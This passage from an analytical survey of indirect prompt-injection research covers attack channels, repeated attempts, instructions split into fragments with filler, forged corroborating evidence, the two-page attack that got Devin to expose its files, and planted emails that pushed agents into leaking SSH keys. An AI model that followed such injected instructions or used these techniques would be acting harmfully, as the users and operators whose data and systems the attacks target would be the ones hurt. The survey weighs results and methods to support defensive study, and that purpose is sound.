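In 13 of the 20 trials with a payload at the second step, the agent finished without making a second call. When asked what meetings were scheduled this week, it checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the payload. Moving the payload from the first step to the second mostly reduced *r*, the chance of reading the payload in the earlier formula, and left *s* almost unchanged. The fall from 57% to 29% at the third step could be a real loss of influence, but it amounts to two fewer successes in seven trials. In one of the two remaining successes, the agent had called the tools out of order and read the payload first. The fourth and fifth steps are outside the expected sequence, so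 an agent could reach them only by making calls the task didn't need.

Rashidi points out that 12 of the 18 successes came from the first tool's output and proposes that operators concentrate their checks there. That may be reasonable for an agent that answers most requests after one lookup. But a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in a turn will read most of its outside text long after the first call. These short tasks can't show whether a payload in the two-hundredth output has more or less effect than one in the first.

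The same distinction matters when interpreting the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which followed none of the payloads. With the payload in the first tool's output, Haiku answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so it never saw the payload in those trials. It called at least one tool in the other 11 and took no harmful action. Only those 11 trials are evidence of resistance at that step. The other nine give an operator little evidence about how an assistant that does open its mail would behave.

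Rashidi also changed the wording of the payload at the first step. Against GPT-4o-mini, a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, one that claimed authority succeeded in 12, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. With so few trials, none of the differences from the authority version is statistically significant, but they are large enough to call for caution when comparing injection points across studies that used different payloads.

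### Which channel carries the payload

An attacker's choice between an email and a web page might matter as much as the wording of the injection. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compared channels on a real virtual machine, where the agent OpenClaw had working test accounts for email and chat, a browser, local files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The benchmark has 169 cases, and the attacker's goals include forwarding a summary of private mail, turning off the firewall and transferring money.

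| Where the attacker writes | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
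| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The fairest comparison is in the middle of this table, where the email, file and web-post cases all use the same ten attack styles and five goals. GLM-5 carried out the attacker's goal in half of the file cases and none of the web-post cases, but the user's request changed along with the channel. The local file was a to-do list the agent had been told to inspect, and the web post was a tutorial it consulted for reference. An agent has more reason to act on the contents of a to-do list than on those of a tutorial.

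The group-chat result needs a different explanation, because all five models failed in every case. Zhao and colleagues traced the failures to OpenClaw's software, which assigned the role "user" to messages from any group member but passed in emails and files as tool results. The attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately, but it only had to post in the group and mention the agent by name.

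The group-chat attacks differed from the others in both role tag and wording, so either could explain the difference in results. The chat messages were direct requests addressed to the agent, while the other channels carried instructions disguised as checklists, approvals or policy updates. Ye and colleagues found that wording mattered more than the tag in the models they probed. To separate the two causes, Zhao and colleagues would need to send the same direct request by email, or relabel the chat messages as tool output. For someone running OpenClaw with these settings, the cause matters little, because a single message from a stranger in the group was enough for an attack to succeed.

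The repository cases are weak evidence about prompt injection itself. There are only four, and they hide the harmful behaviour in code, so an agent can fail by running a package without following any written instruction.

A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many cases the benchmark includes from each channel. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of the 169 cases (10.7%), and 15 of those failures were in group chats. On the other channels it failed in 3 of 154, or about 2%. An operator who disconnects the agent from group chats would face a rate closer to 2%, while one who runs it mainly in group chats would probably face a rate above 10.7%. Each case ran only once per model, so the results don't show how often a payload that failed would have succeeded if the model had read it again.

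### Ten payloads or ten readings

An attacker with one injection point may still get many chances, in one of two ways. The clerk might send ten differently worded emails over ten weeks, each of which the assistant reads once. Or the clerk might get one support ticket into the document store, where the assistant reads the same words ten times. Researchers often describe both as "ten attempts", but the results can be very different.

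Suppose an attacker has written ten payloads, one of which always works on a particular assistant while the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%. Trying each payload once guarantees a success, but picking one at random and leaving it to be read ten times gives only a 10% chance, because a payload that fails once will fail every time. If instead every payload has an independent 10% chance at each reading, the average rate is still 10%, but both strategies succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

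Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, came close to measuring the two separately. They ran each automated search four times, from different random starting points, on each of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo. They then ran each of the four resulting payloads six times, for 24 runs per pair.

TAP, one of their search methods, needs no access to the target's weights. One model proposes payloads, a second scores how the agent responds, and the search keeps revising the most promising candidates. In the single-task version, the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask. In the universal version, which is closer to the clerk's situation, the attacker knows only the general kind of work and must find wording that works across many requests.

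Against GPT-5, the single-task attack succeeded in 4.5% of runs and the universal attack in 4.7%. But the universal attack succeeded at least once in about 30% of pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task attack. An operator who saw only the per-run rates would miss this difference.

Those shares are also far lower than they would be if the attack had the same independent chance of success in every run on every pair. In that case, a rate of 4.5–4.7% over 24 runs would have produced at least one success in about two-thirds of the pairs. Instead, the successes clustered in a minority of pairs, where the single-task attack worked in roughly a third of runs and the universal attack in about a sixth. More attempts against the remaining pairs would probably have gained the attacker little. The totals don't show how the successes were spread over the four payloads. One payload that worked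 six times out of six and three that never worked would give the same total as four that each worked once or twice. An attacker could plant any one of the four and expect it to work eventually only in the second case.

Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG, a gradient-based method that needs the target's weights and is from the same family as the search in *ObliInjection*. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23–24% of runs, compared with about 45% for TAP. In a further test on two of the four AgentDojo environments, replacing the gradient with random guesses did not lower the success rate. Knowing the weights seems to have helped less here than being able to try a payload on the agent and read its reply. Payloads that GCG optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the researchers chose cases where the optimisation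 had worked on the original model. *ObliInjection* transferred much better, with 24% success on GPT-4o, but the targets differ and so do the goals, since an AgentDojo attack must cause a specific action.

The model used to write the payloads also made a large difference. When GPT-5 wrote the universal payloads, 4.7% of runs against GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them. The universal attack never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel environment, which the researchers had left out of the search.

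*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an attacking system that gets up to ten attempts at each test case. It receives feedback on whether each attempt worked and uses it to rewrite the payload, so every attempt tries a different one. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner succeeded in 6 of 21 cases (28.6%) on the first attempt and in 9 (42.9%) within ten. If each attempt had had an independent 28.6% chance of success, ten attempts would have brought success in about 97% of cases.

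Before its first attempt on a test case, PIMiner had already built a library of strategies by attacking other cases, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models it practised on. In an earlier public competition that supplied the test cases, human attackers succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 only about 1% of the time on a first attempt. A one-attempt success rate therefore means little without knowing what the attacker did beforehand.

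Within ten attempts on the same 21 cases, PIMiner succeeded 76.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1. It succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in one of the 21 cases and in one of 30 cases from AgentDojo. PIMiner had not been run on any of these three models beforehand, so familiarity doesn't explain why it succeeded more often against two of them than against Sonnet 4.5.

The clerk in the earlier example would struggle to use a system like this on the manufacturer's assistant. The system requires feedback on whether each attempt worked, and someone who emails a company from outside often won't get any. The clerk could practise on a copy of the same product, then send the attack that worked best once.

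### How recent models do

The makers of most of these models have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest model in these experiments, resisted all 40 of the AgentDojo attacks in the test by Chang and colleagues but failed on 17.5% of the rewritten versions. They chose Luna partly for its strong results on those 40 cases, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, produced the rewritten attacks to fit a description, without any tuning against Luna, and 35 of the 40 matched the description on the first try. With 40 cases, 17.5% is a rough estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 32%.

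The rewritten attacks stayed on the user's subject and changed the content of something the agent was already going to do. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the payloads that worked on GPT-5, which presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's request. Commands that claimed authority and told the agent to drop its task largely failed against GPT-5, though they often succeeded at once against the small Qwen model. Newer models may have become better at recognising such interruptions without becoming much better at detecting a wrong detail in a plausible document. That would explain why they do so well on older benchmarks, where most attacks interrupt the task, but two experiments with different models are weak evidence for it.

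Chang and colleagues ran the rewritten cases with added defences too. CaMeL, which separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, cut attack success to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads them, left attack success at 7.5% and task completion at 90%. A small text classifier also brought attacks down to 7.5%, at the cost of reducing task completion to 40%. With MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request, attacks succeeded 20% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence at all. (A difference of one case in 40 is well within chance.)

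Developers run larger tests of this kind before release and report them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers adaptive attacks and a benchmark called ART, which grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of ART is private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test cases but also prevents outsiders from rerunning them to see how quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

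## What several injection points in one task add

A clerk who controls both an email and the shipping-status page could put the whole instruction in each (redundant payloads) or split it between them (complementary payloads). The clerk could also use the page to back up a false statement in the email, so that an assistant that checks the statement finds it confirmed.

If the assistant never opens the page, complementary payloads fail, as in the earlier *r*ᵐ calculation, but redundant ones can still work. A false statement elsewhere loses the page's support, though the assistant might still act on it.

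Researchers have measured complementary payloads in some detail. The case for the other two uses rests mainly on arithmetic and individual demonstrations.

### Copies of one instruction

A second copy gives the attacker a second chance, but the earlier calculation showed that it adds less if the model treats all copies alike. AgentDojo's success rates don't show how much it adds in practice, because the number of copies changes along with the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition with 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a graphical interface. It doesn't show this either, because each scenario has a single designated injection point.

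Extra copies also give a filter more chances to detect the attack. Suppose a filter detects each copy half the time, independently. With three copies, it will detect at least one 87.5% of the time, which helps the operator if a single detection stops the task. But if the filter only deletes the copies it detects, the extra copies help the attacker, because at least one of the three will get through 87.5% of the time.

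### Sources that vouch for one another

An agent that doubts a claim may look for evidence elsewhere. An attacker who controls the second source can supply it.

In *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had created a script containing commands to delete files, but refused to run it because the operation was risky and unrelated to the user's task. The researchers then added a false error to the application's log and presented the same script in a README, a project's instruction file, as the necessary fix for that error. This time the agent ran the script.

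This is one demonstration, and it changed two sources at once. The README might have been enough by itself, because it gave the script a purpose that the agent could connect to its task. A run with the altered README and the original log would show how much the false error added.

Rong and colleagues built a similar move into their automated attack system, Conartist. When the agent refuses because it can't find a file or an identifier that would support a claim, the system can plant the missing evidence, which they call "evidence forgery". If the agent explains its refusal in detail, an attacker who can read the explanation can therefore learn what to forge.

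The attacker still needs write access to the place where the agent looks. The clerk could invent a tracking number and display it on the supplier's page, but couldn't add a matching entry to the manufacturer's accounts. Two sources controlled by the same person shouldn't count as independent confirmation, but the agent often can't tell who controls them.

### The two pages that steered Devin

The clearest public case of complementary payloads is the attack on Devin, Cognition's coding agent. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* described how two web pages led Devin to make the files on its own machine public.

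Devin had a tool that could give a public web address to a local port, a numbered channel through which a program accepts network connections. The tool was meant to let a user try out a website that Devin was building, and Devin could call it without asking anyone. The security researcher Johann Rehberger wanted to use a web page to make Devin give an attacker access to its files. Devin had to do three things: start a web server that served the files, use the tool to open that server to the internet, and send the resulting address to the attacker.

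Devin refused at first, so Rehberger divided the work between two pages:

1. The first page got Devin to start the server, which made the files available only locally, and then sent it to the second page.
2. The second page got Devin to open the server's port to the internet and leak the public address through a request for an image.

Devin started a local server and opened it to the internet, so anyone with the address could read the files. Starting a local server is routine in web development, and the tool Devin used was meant to open running servers to the internet. Rehberger says the attack worked because separating the actions made them less obvious.

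That explanation is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't establish it. The post doesn't report how many attempts failed with one page or succeeded with two, and the wording presumably changed along with the number of pages, so a better-written single page might have worked. Devin also wasn't generally hard to attack. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a post from two days earlier which found that Devin had no protection against injected instructions to run arbitrary commands.

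The second injection point cost the attacker very little. Anybody who can publish one web page can publish two, and Devin only had to come across the first, which contained directions to the second. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding each of two unconnected pages, and the two chances are independent, it will read both 1% of the time. If the first page sends it to the second and the agent follows the link 80% of the time, it will read both 8% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative.)

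*WebTrap* (2026) automates this kind of relay for agents that control a browser. A language model writes a first-stage text whose only purpose is to direct the agent to the next injection point. The agent is then meant to return to the user's task and finish it, which gives the user less reason to investigate.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged it within days but didn't answer his later questions about a fix, and he published after more than 120 days. He had recommended that Devin ask the user to approve such actions through a channel outside the chat, where injected text couldn't supply the approval.

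### Two fragments and a cue

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested whether an agent will assemble an instruction that it never receives whole. Their attack has two fragments and a cue. One fragment might describe an action and the other its target. The fragments share a label, and the cue tells the agent to find them, combine them and act on the result. None of the three is allowed to contain the complete instruction, and the cue must not mention the particular action, target, tool or data.

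The researchers embed the fragments in ordinary filler text. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fragments, *c* is the cue and *h* is filler with a length of *L* tokens, the payload is

Insert(*h*; *f*₁, *f*₂) || *c*.

The two fragments go at random positions in the filler, and the cue comes at the end, after the agent has read both. A search then rewrites the fragments and the cue while the positions and the filler stay fixed.

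The search tries candidates on the real target agent. Nine versions go first. In each later round, GPT-4.1 writes six new versions from four of the earlier ones, guided by their scores and a description of what the agent did. A successful attack scores 10. GPT-4o gives failures between 1 and 9, so a payload that made the agent call the right tool with the wrong recipient beats one that the agent ignored. The search ends after a success, after eight rounds without improvement, or after 20 rounds, so the most runs it can use on one case is

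9 + (20 × 6) = 129.

The attacker can watch every tool call during the search but can't see the model's weights. The clerk would need a copy of the manufacturer's assistant, set up the same way, to watch those calls.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models as agents for email, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and Slack (a workplace messaging service). Each of the three settings had three user tasks and nine attacker goals, giving 81 pairs of task and goal per model. The goals involved stealing data, deleting it or damaging someone's reputation. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on a payload that stated the whole instruction openly and had no filler.

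| Model | Explicit instruction | Fragments in one tool output, 8,000 tokens of filler | Fragments in separate outputs, 8,000 tokens | Fragments in separate outputs, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
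| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that, with both fragments in one tool output, the attack succeeded on 61.4% of pairs on average, compared with 32.8% for the explicit instruction. Both fragments and the cue sit in a single retrieved item, such as one long email. An attacker with single-point access could therefore carry out the whole attack, so the result isn't evidence about several injection points.

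The gain was largest on some of the models that resisted explicit instructions. The attack success rate rose from 9.9% to 71.6% on Qwen-3.6-27B but hardly changed on GPT-4.1. On Ministral-3-14B, an explicit attack built with TAP succeeded 84.0% of the time, far more often than the fragments. GPT-5.6-Luna was the most resistant. The fragments succeeded on 7 of its 81 pairs, all in the email setting, and the explicit instruction succeeded on one.

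### Why the filler matters

To find out what made the fragments work, Lee and colleagues tested complete and fragmented instructions with and without filler, and ran a new search for each combination. They used only the four models on which the attack had gained most, so the averages are higher than they would be across all seven.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
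| Two fragments and a cue | 0% | 75.3% |

Filler did not help the complete instruction. Without filler, the fragments failed on all 324 pairs, even though the search could make up to 129 attempts at each. Dividing an instruction is therefore no advantage in itself, and in these tests it was a handicap unless something separated the fragments.

With only 2,000 tokens of filler, the same four models failed on about 70% of pairs. That is roughly 1,500 words, which is unusually long for an email about a pump but normal for a policy or a contract. Across all seven models, the attack success rate rose from 54.1% at 2,000 tokens to 61.4% at 8,000 and then levelled off.

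The reason for the jump is unclear. Labelled fragments right next to an order to combine them may look suspicious. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work in which models refused harmful requests that were stated directly but complied with the same requests after piecing them together from a long context. Their own experiment shows that separating the fragments matters, but not what the model does differently.

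They also removed pieces from attacks that had already succeeded. The cue alone never worked. One fragment with the cue worked between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model and setting. The highest rates were on Gemma-4-31B with the second fragment, so in some cases that fragment revealed most of the instruction and left the agent little to reconstruct. The tests didn't include a rerun of the intact payloads, some of which might also have failed a second time, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

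The same caution applies to the 61.4%, which is the share of pairs for which the search found a payload that worked at least once in up to 129 tries against that exact task. If every run had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.7% would be enough to produce that figure, though the real chances surely varied a lot between pairs. The clerk, who would send only one email, shouldn't expect it to work 61% of the time. The comparison with the explicit instruction is still fair, because both had the same number of tries.

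Without the search, though, the fragmented attack succeeded on only 5.1% of pairs. Repeating the searches from three random starting points on four of the models gave similar results each time, so luck in a particular search doesn't explain the gap between fragments and explicit instructions.

### The same attack in separate tool outputs

Lee and colleagues then put the two fragments in different tool outputs, which requires the attacker to control more than one piece of retrieved content. The average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000, compared with 61.4% and 60.8% when both fragments were in a single output.

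Spreading the fragments out made the attack less successful on average, but the effect varied widely between models. With 8,000 tokens, success on Qwen-3.6-27B fell from 58 of the 81 pairs (71.6%) to 3 (3.7%), while on Ministral-3-14B it rose from 61.7% to 85.2%. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack at both lengths.

Three other things changed. The first output contained a short primer that encouraged the agent to remember related information and combine it, each fragment appeared three times within its output, and the search now had to improve the primer too. Lee and colleagues warn that the result doesn't isolate the effect of separate outputs. The primer and the repetition were presumably meant to help the attack. If they did, the separation itself may have hurt the attack more than the averages suggest. But the primer and the repetition could also have made the payload easier for some models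 to detect.

An attack split across two sources can fail because the agent read both fragments but didn't combine them, or because it never opened the second source. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases. In Rashidi's small study, GPT-4o-mini often finished without making the second tool call. An agent that did the same here would look resistant to fragmented attacks only because it hadn't read the second fragment.

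The separated fragments, at 40.7%, still did better than the explicit instruction, at 32.8%. Part of that advantage depends on which explicit attack is used for comparison. Lee and colleagues tested four, and the average across models is 41.1% when the most successful one is used for each model. Choosing the best attack after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well explicit attacks work. Even so, an attacker with one injection point and a choice of methods would have done about as well as one who split the instruction over separate outputs with 8,000 tokens of filler.

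Controlling a second injection point can't make an attacker's best option worse, because the attacker can always ignore that point. But the attacker may still choose a worse option, and on Qwen-3.6-27B splitting the fragments would have been a bad mistake. The experiment compares ways of using access, so a low score for one of them doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve with that access.

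An attacker might still accept a lower success rate to get past a filter that inspects each input separately, or to fit the injection into places with room for only a few words.

### Several steps from one source

A single document can set off a long series of actions, so papers on "multi-step" prompt injection are not necessarily about several injection points. For this reason, Chang and colleagues count the inputs an attacker supplies, not the steps the agent takes. One page that told Devin to start a server, open it to the internet and send off the address would be a single-payload attack with three steps.

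StepJack, a 2026 benchmark by Zhan, Rafiey and colleagues, appears to use several payloads. According to Chang and colleagues, it targets agents that operate a graphical interface and spreads the attack across multiple pieces of external content, so that the attack takes effect only when the agent processes them together. Rong and colleagues describe it as a method that breaks a harmful goal into a series of harmless-looking subgoals. These descriptions can both be true of the same attack, since one concerns where the text is placed and the other what the agent does.

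Conartist is harder to classify. It alternates between planting false but relevant information in something the agent will read and building on that information by presenting a harmful action as the next step in the user's task. These moves can use different sources, as with the log and the README, but the system could also make both in a single file.

Rong and colleagues ran Conartist on ClawBench, their own set of 576 attack cases for the agent OpenClaw, with up to three attempts per case. They compared it with four other methods, including StepJack and MUZZLE, an automated attack originally built for web agents.

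| Target model | Conartist | Best of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 32.1% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.2% | 5.6% |

StepJack's scores in these tests were therefore no higher than those in the right-hand column, although Rong and colleagues had to adapt some of the rival methods to OpenClaw. Conartist also succeeded in 16 cases (66.7%) on the Reddit portion of RedTeamCUA, a separate benchmark, compared with 9 (37.5%) for MUZZLE, but that portion has only 24 cases.

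These rates don't separate cases in which Conartist wrote to one source from those in which it wrote to several. While developing an attack, Conartist not only has extra places to write but can also read the agent's execution record, change files and pages as the agent works, and use the reasons for one refusal to plan the next move. On Qwen3.5-Plus, it succeeded in 15.6% of cases on the first attempt and 32.1% within three attempts, so about half of its successes came after a failed attempt.

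Before attacking, the system in *Conartist* runs ordinary tasks and records how often the agent reads each resource, which gives an estimate of *r*, the chance that the agent reads the payload. The *r*ᵐ formula multiplies these chances as though they were independent, but an agent that opens an error log while repairing a program is probably more likely to open the README too. If it reads each in 80% of tasks, independence implies that it reads both in 64%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. When an attacker splits an instruction across sources that the agent tends to read during the same task, the chance that it reads every part falls less than the formula predicts.

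Other researchers have found multi-step attacks much less effective. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those attacks used hand-written templates on web tasks, whereas Conartist adapted to each refusal and mostly attacked OpenClaw's tools. That adaptation probably explains much of the gap on GPT-5.4, where the templates succeeded 0% of the time and Conartist 21.4%. These results give no reason to think that the number of injection points caused the gap.

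### Fragments in security logs

Security logs are an unusually convenient place for complementary payloads. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes a common design in which software fetches a batch of log entries, puts them in a language model's prompt, and asks the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Attackers choose some of the text in these entries because the logs record what they do. For example, if an attacker tries to log in with a made-up username, the log of failed attempts may include that username.

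*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies injections that reach a model through logs, including a technique called Context Stitching. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the attacker splits an injection into fragments, puts them in several log entries, and relies on the model to combine them.

The clerk with an email and a web page needs the assistant to open both. An attacker who produces ten log entries in a minute can expect an analyst's next query to fetch many of them together, so the chance of the model reading every fragment may be close to the chance of it reading any. The attacker may also have to split the instruction, because a username field might be too short to hold all of it. Legitimate entries would often fall between the attacker's and might separate the fragments as filler did in *Divide and Inject*, though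 log lines are very different from the text in that experiment.

Whether a payload split across log entries counts as multi-point access depends on how the entries got there. Ten failed logins all pass through one form, which is arguably one injection point used ten times. If some fragments arrive through the login form and others through requests to a web server, the attacker controls two injection points. The model reads several fragments in both cases, but blocking the login form would stop the whole attack in the first case and only part of it in the second.

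### Varying only the number of points

*Divide and Inject* comes fairly close to testing how much an extra injection point adds, but it changes both the payload and the number of outputs. *Conartist* changes the attacker's strategy as well. A cleaner experiment would keep the user's task, the model and the exact wording of the payload the same, and use only tasks that require the agent to read two sources. It would then compare planting the payload in the first source only, in the second only, and in both.

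Suppose each of two copies succeeds 20% of the time alone. Planting both should succeed 36% of the time if the copies act independently, and 20% if the model always follows both or neither. A rate above 36% would suggest that agreement between sources makes the model more likely to follow the instruction, and a rate below 20% would suggest that repetition makes it less likely to. The same experiment could therefore measure redundancy and give a first indication of whether corroboration works.

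For complementary payloads, the researchers would keep the same fragments, cue and total amount of filler, leave out the primer, and move one fragment from the first output to the second. They should also record whether the agent opened both outputs. Running one fixed payload many times would take little compute. If they instead searched for the best payload for each arrangement, as Lee and colleagues did, 81 pairs at up to 129 runs each would take up to 10,449 runs for each model and arrangement. The search would be a fairer test of what an adaptive attacker could do with the extra access, but the wording would no longer be the same in both arrangements.

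## Getting a planted document retrieved from a corpus

The clerk's support ticket could reach every employee for years, but only through searches that return it. It has to outrank nearly everything else in the company's document store, because the software passes only the top *k* passages to the model. Similarly, an email has to be among the few that a mailbox search returns.

### Two conditions that pull against each other

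*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names two conditions that a planted text must meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the text ranks in the top *k* for the attacker's target question. The *generation condition* is that the model then gives the attacker's answer. For a single question, these correspond to *r* and *s* in the earlier formulas.

Their attack plants false information rather than the instructions used in indirect prompt injection. The difference matters for the generation condition, but a retriever scores both kinds of text the same way.

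A text can meet either condition perfectly and fail the other. For example, a copy of the question is the text most similar to it, but gives the model no information. Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question.

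| What the attacker plants | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised only to sway the model | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction that contains the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by a false passage | 96% | 97% |

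The last row is PoisonedRAG in its simplest form. The attacker writes the text in two parts, one for each condition, and joins them.

The conditions are easier to reconcile when the payload is about the same subject as the question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, false passages filled 99% of the retrieval slots without the question prepended, and the attack succeeded every time. A false statement about a pump is already similar to a question about pumps. Adding an order to forward a contract makes a ticket less similar to that question, because a single vector represents the whole passage.

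### A few words that bring a payload into the top five

Many tests of indirect injection assume the payload will be retrieved, for instance by having the user ask for the "latest email" when that email contains it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested retrieval on 11 standard corpora of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. They took 100 natural queries from each corpus, planted one text per query telling the model to answer "Yes" to everything, and checked whether that text appeared in the top five results.

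On its own, the planted text never appeared in the top five results on any corpus. Putting a copy of the query in front of it helped, but often not enough to get it into the top five. On ArguAna, a corpus of arguments, this worked only about 20% of the time.

The researchers then added a *trigger fragment*, a short string whose only job is to make the passage's vector more similar to the query's. Let *a* be the payload, *t* the trigger fragment, and sim(*q*, *z*) the similarity between a query *q* and a passage *z*. If *c*₅(*q*) is the similarity of the fifth-best clean passage, the payload enters the top five when

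sim(*q*, *t* || *a*) > *c*₅(*q*).

The attacker can't see the corpus, so they don't know *c*₅ and can only make the left side as large as possible. A computer search tries many short strings, measures the similarity each one produces, and concentrates on the words in the best ones. The attacker needs a guess at the query and access to the same embedding model (the encoder that turns text into vectors), but not that model's weights or any contact with the company's assistant.

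Fragments of 5 to 10 tokens brought the retrieval rate close to 100% on seven of the corpora. ArguAna and MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, were harder, but about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80%. A search used at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's small model. A clerk could therefore prepare tickets for 50 different questions for about $10.

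According to the paper's abstract, retrieval is near 100% across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models. The main tests ran all 11 corpora on one embedding model, and all 8 models on one corpus, a set of financial questions called FiQA. That covers 18 of the 88 possible combinations, though nothing in the results suggests the others would be very different.

Corpus size made no visible difference, but competition for the query did. On MS MARCO, *c*₅ averaged 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 for those where it succeeded. A ticket about an obscure valve might need little help to reach the top five, while one about the returns policy would have to outrank every policy document, memo and old ticket on the subject.

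An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model may fail. Fragments optimised on the smallest Qwen3 model brought the payload into the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Fragments optimised on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested. The fragment's position also mattered on OpenAI's model. A fragment that worked 80% of the time at the start of the text almost never worked when Chang, Bao and colleagues moved it to position 20, although fragments optimised for the end of the text still reached 60%. An attacker who adds text to a long file doesn't control where the software will split it into chunks, so a short ticket that forms a single chunk may be the safer choice.

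All of these systems retrieved by vector similarity alone. Many commercial systems also match keywords or have a second model re-rank the best candidates, and they might retrieve a string of loosely related words less often. The paper didn't test either arrangement.

### From one retrieved email to stolen keys

Chang, Bao and colleagues also tested the whole attack, from the search to the harmful action. They took one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions the employee might ask about it. For each question they planted one email designed to make the assistant run a script that sent out the user's SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines).

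When a single GPT-4o agent handled the request, it ran the script in 2–4% of trials. In a multi-agent system, where one agent assigned the work and others searched the mail or ran code, the rate was 72% with the trigger fragment and 80% with the fragment and a copy of the user's question. (The abstract says "over 80%", but the results table gives 80%, which is 40 of 50 trials.)

The researchers suggest that the agent running the code receives only a request from a trusted agent, not the email behind it. That may well be right, but they also rewrote the payload for the multi-agent system, so the number of agents can't explain the whole increase from 4% to 80%. For GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, the rate rose from 22–26% to 36–42%.

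When the researchers placed the bare payload in the multi-agent system's context, GPT-4o leaked the keys in only 58% of trials. The text that helps a payload rank well can therefore also make the model more likely to act on it, perhaps because an email that opens with the user's question looks like an answer to it. The effect wasn't consistent across the other attacks, and the estimates are rough, with 50 trials each. Still, an evaluator can't safely measure *s* with one text and *r* with another and multiply them.

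The agent tests covered only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and its smaller version. A newer model might refuse to run the script, but the embedding model decides the ranking, so switching to a newer model could keep the email out of the top five only if that model worded its searches differently.

### From five planted passages to one

PoisonedRAG's best-known results come from planting five passages per question. The attack succeeded against PaLM 2, an older Google model, 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Its success rate across all eight models tested was 88–99%. The planted passages filled 89–100% of the five places in the prompt, so the model had almost no other evidence. When the system retrieved more than five passages, the extra ones were clean and the attack succeeded less often.

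The five passages are redundant payloads, like five tickets about the same pump. A single ticket would be much easier to place unnoticed.

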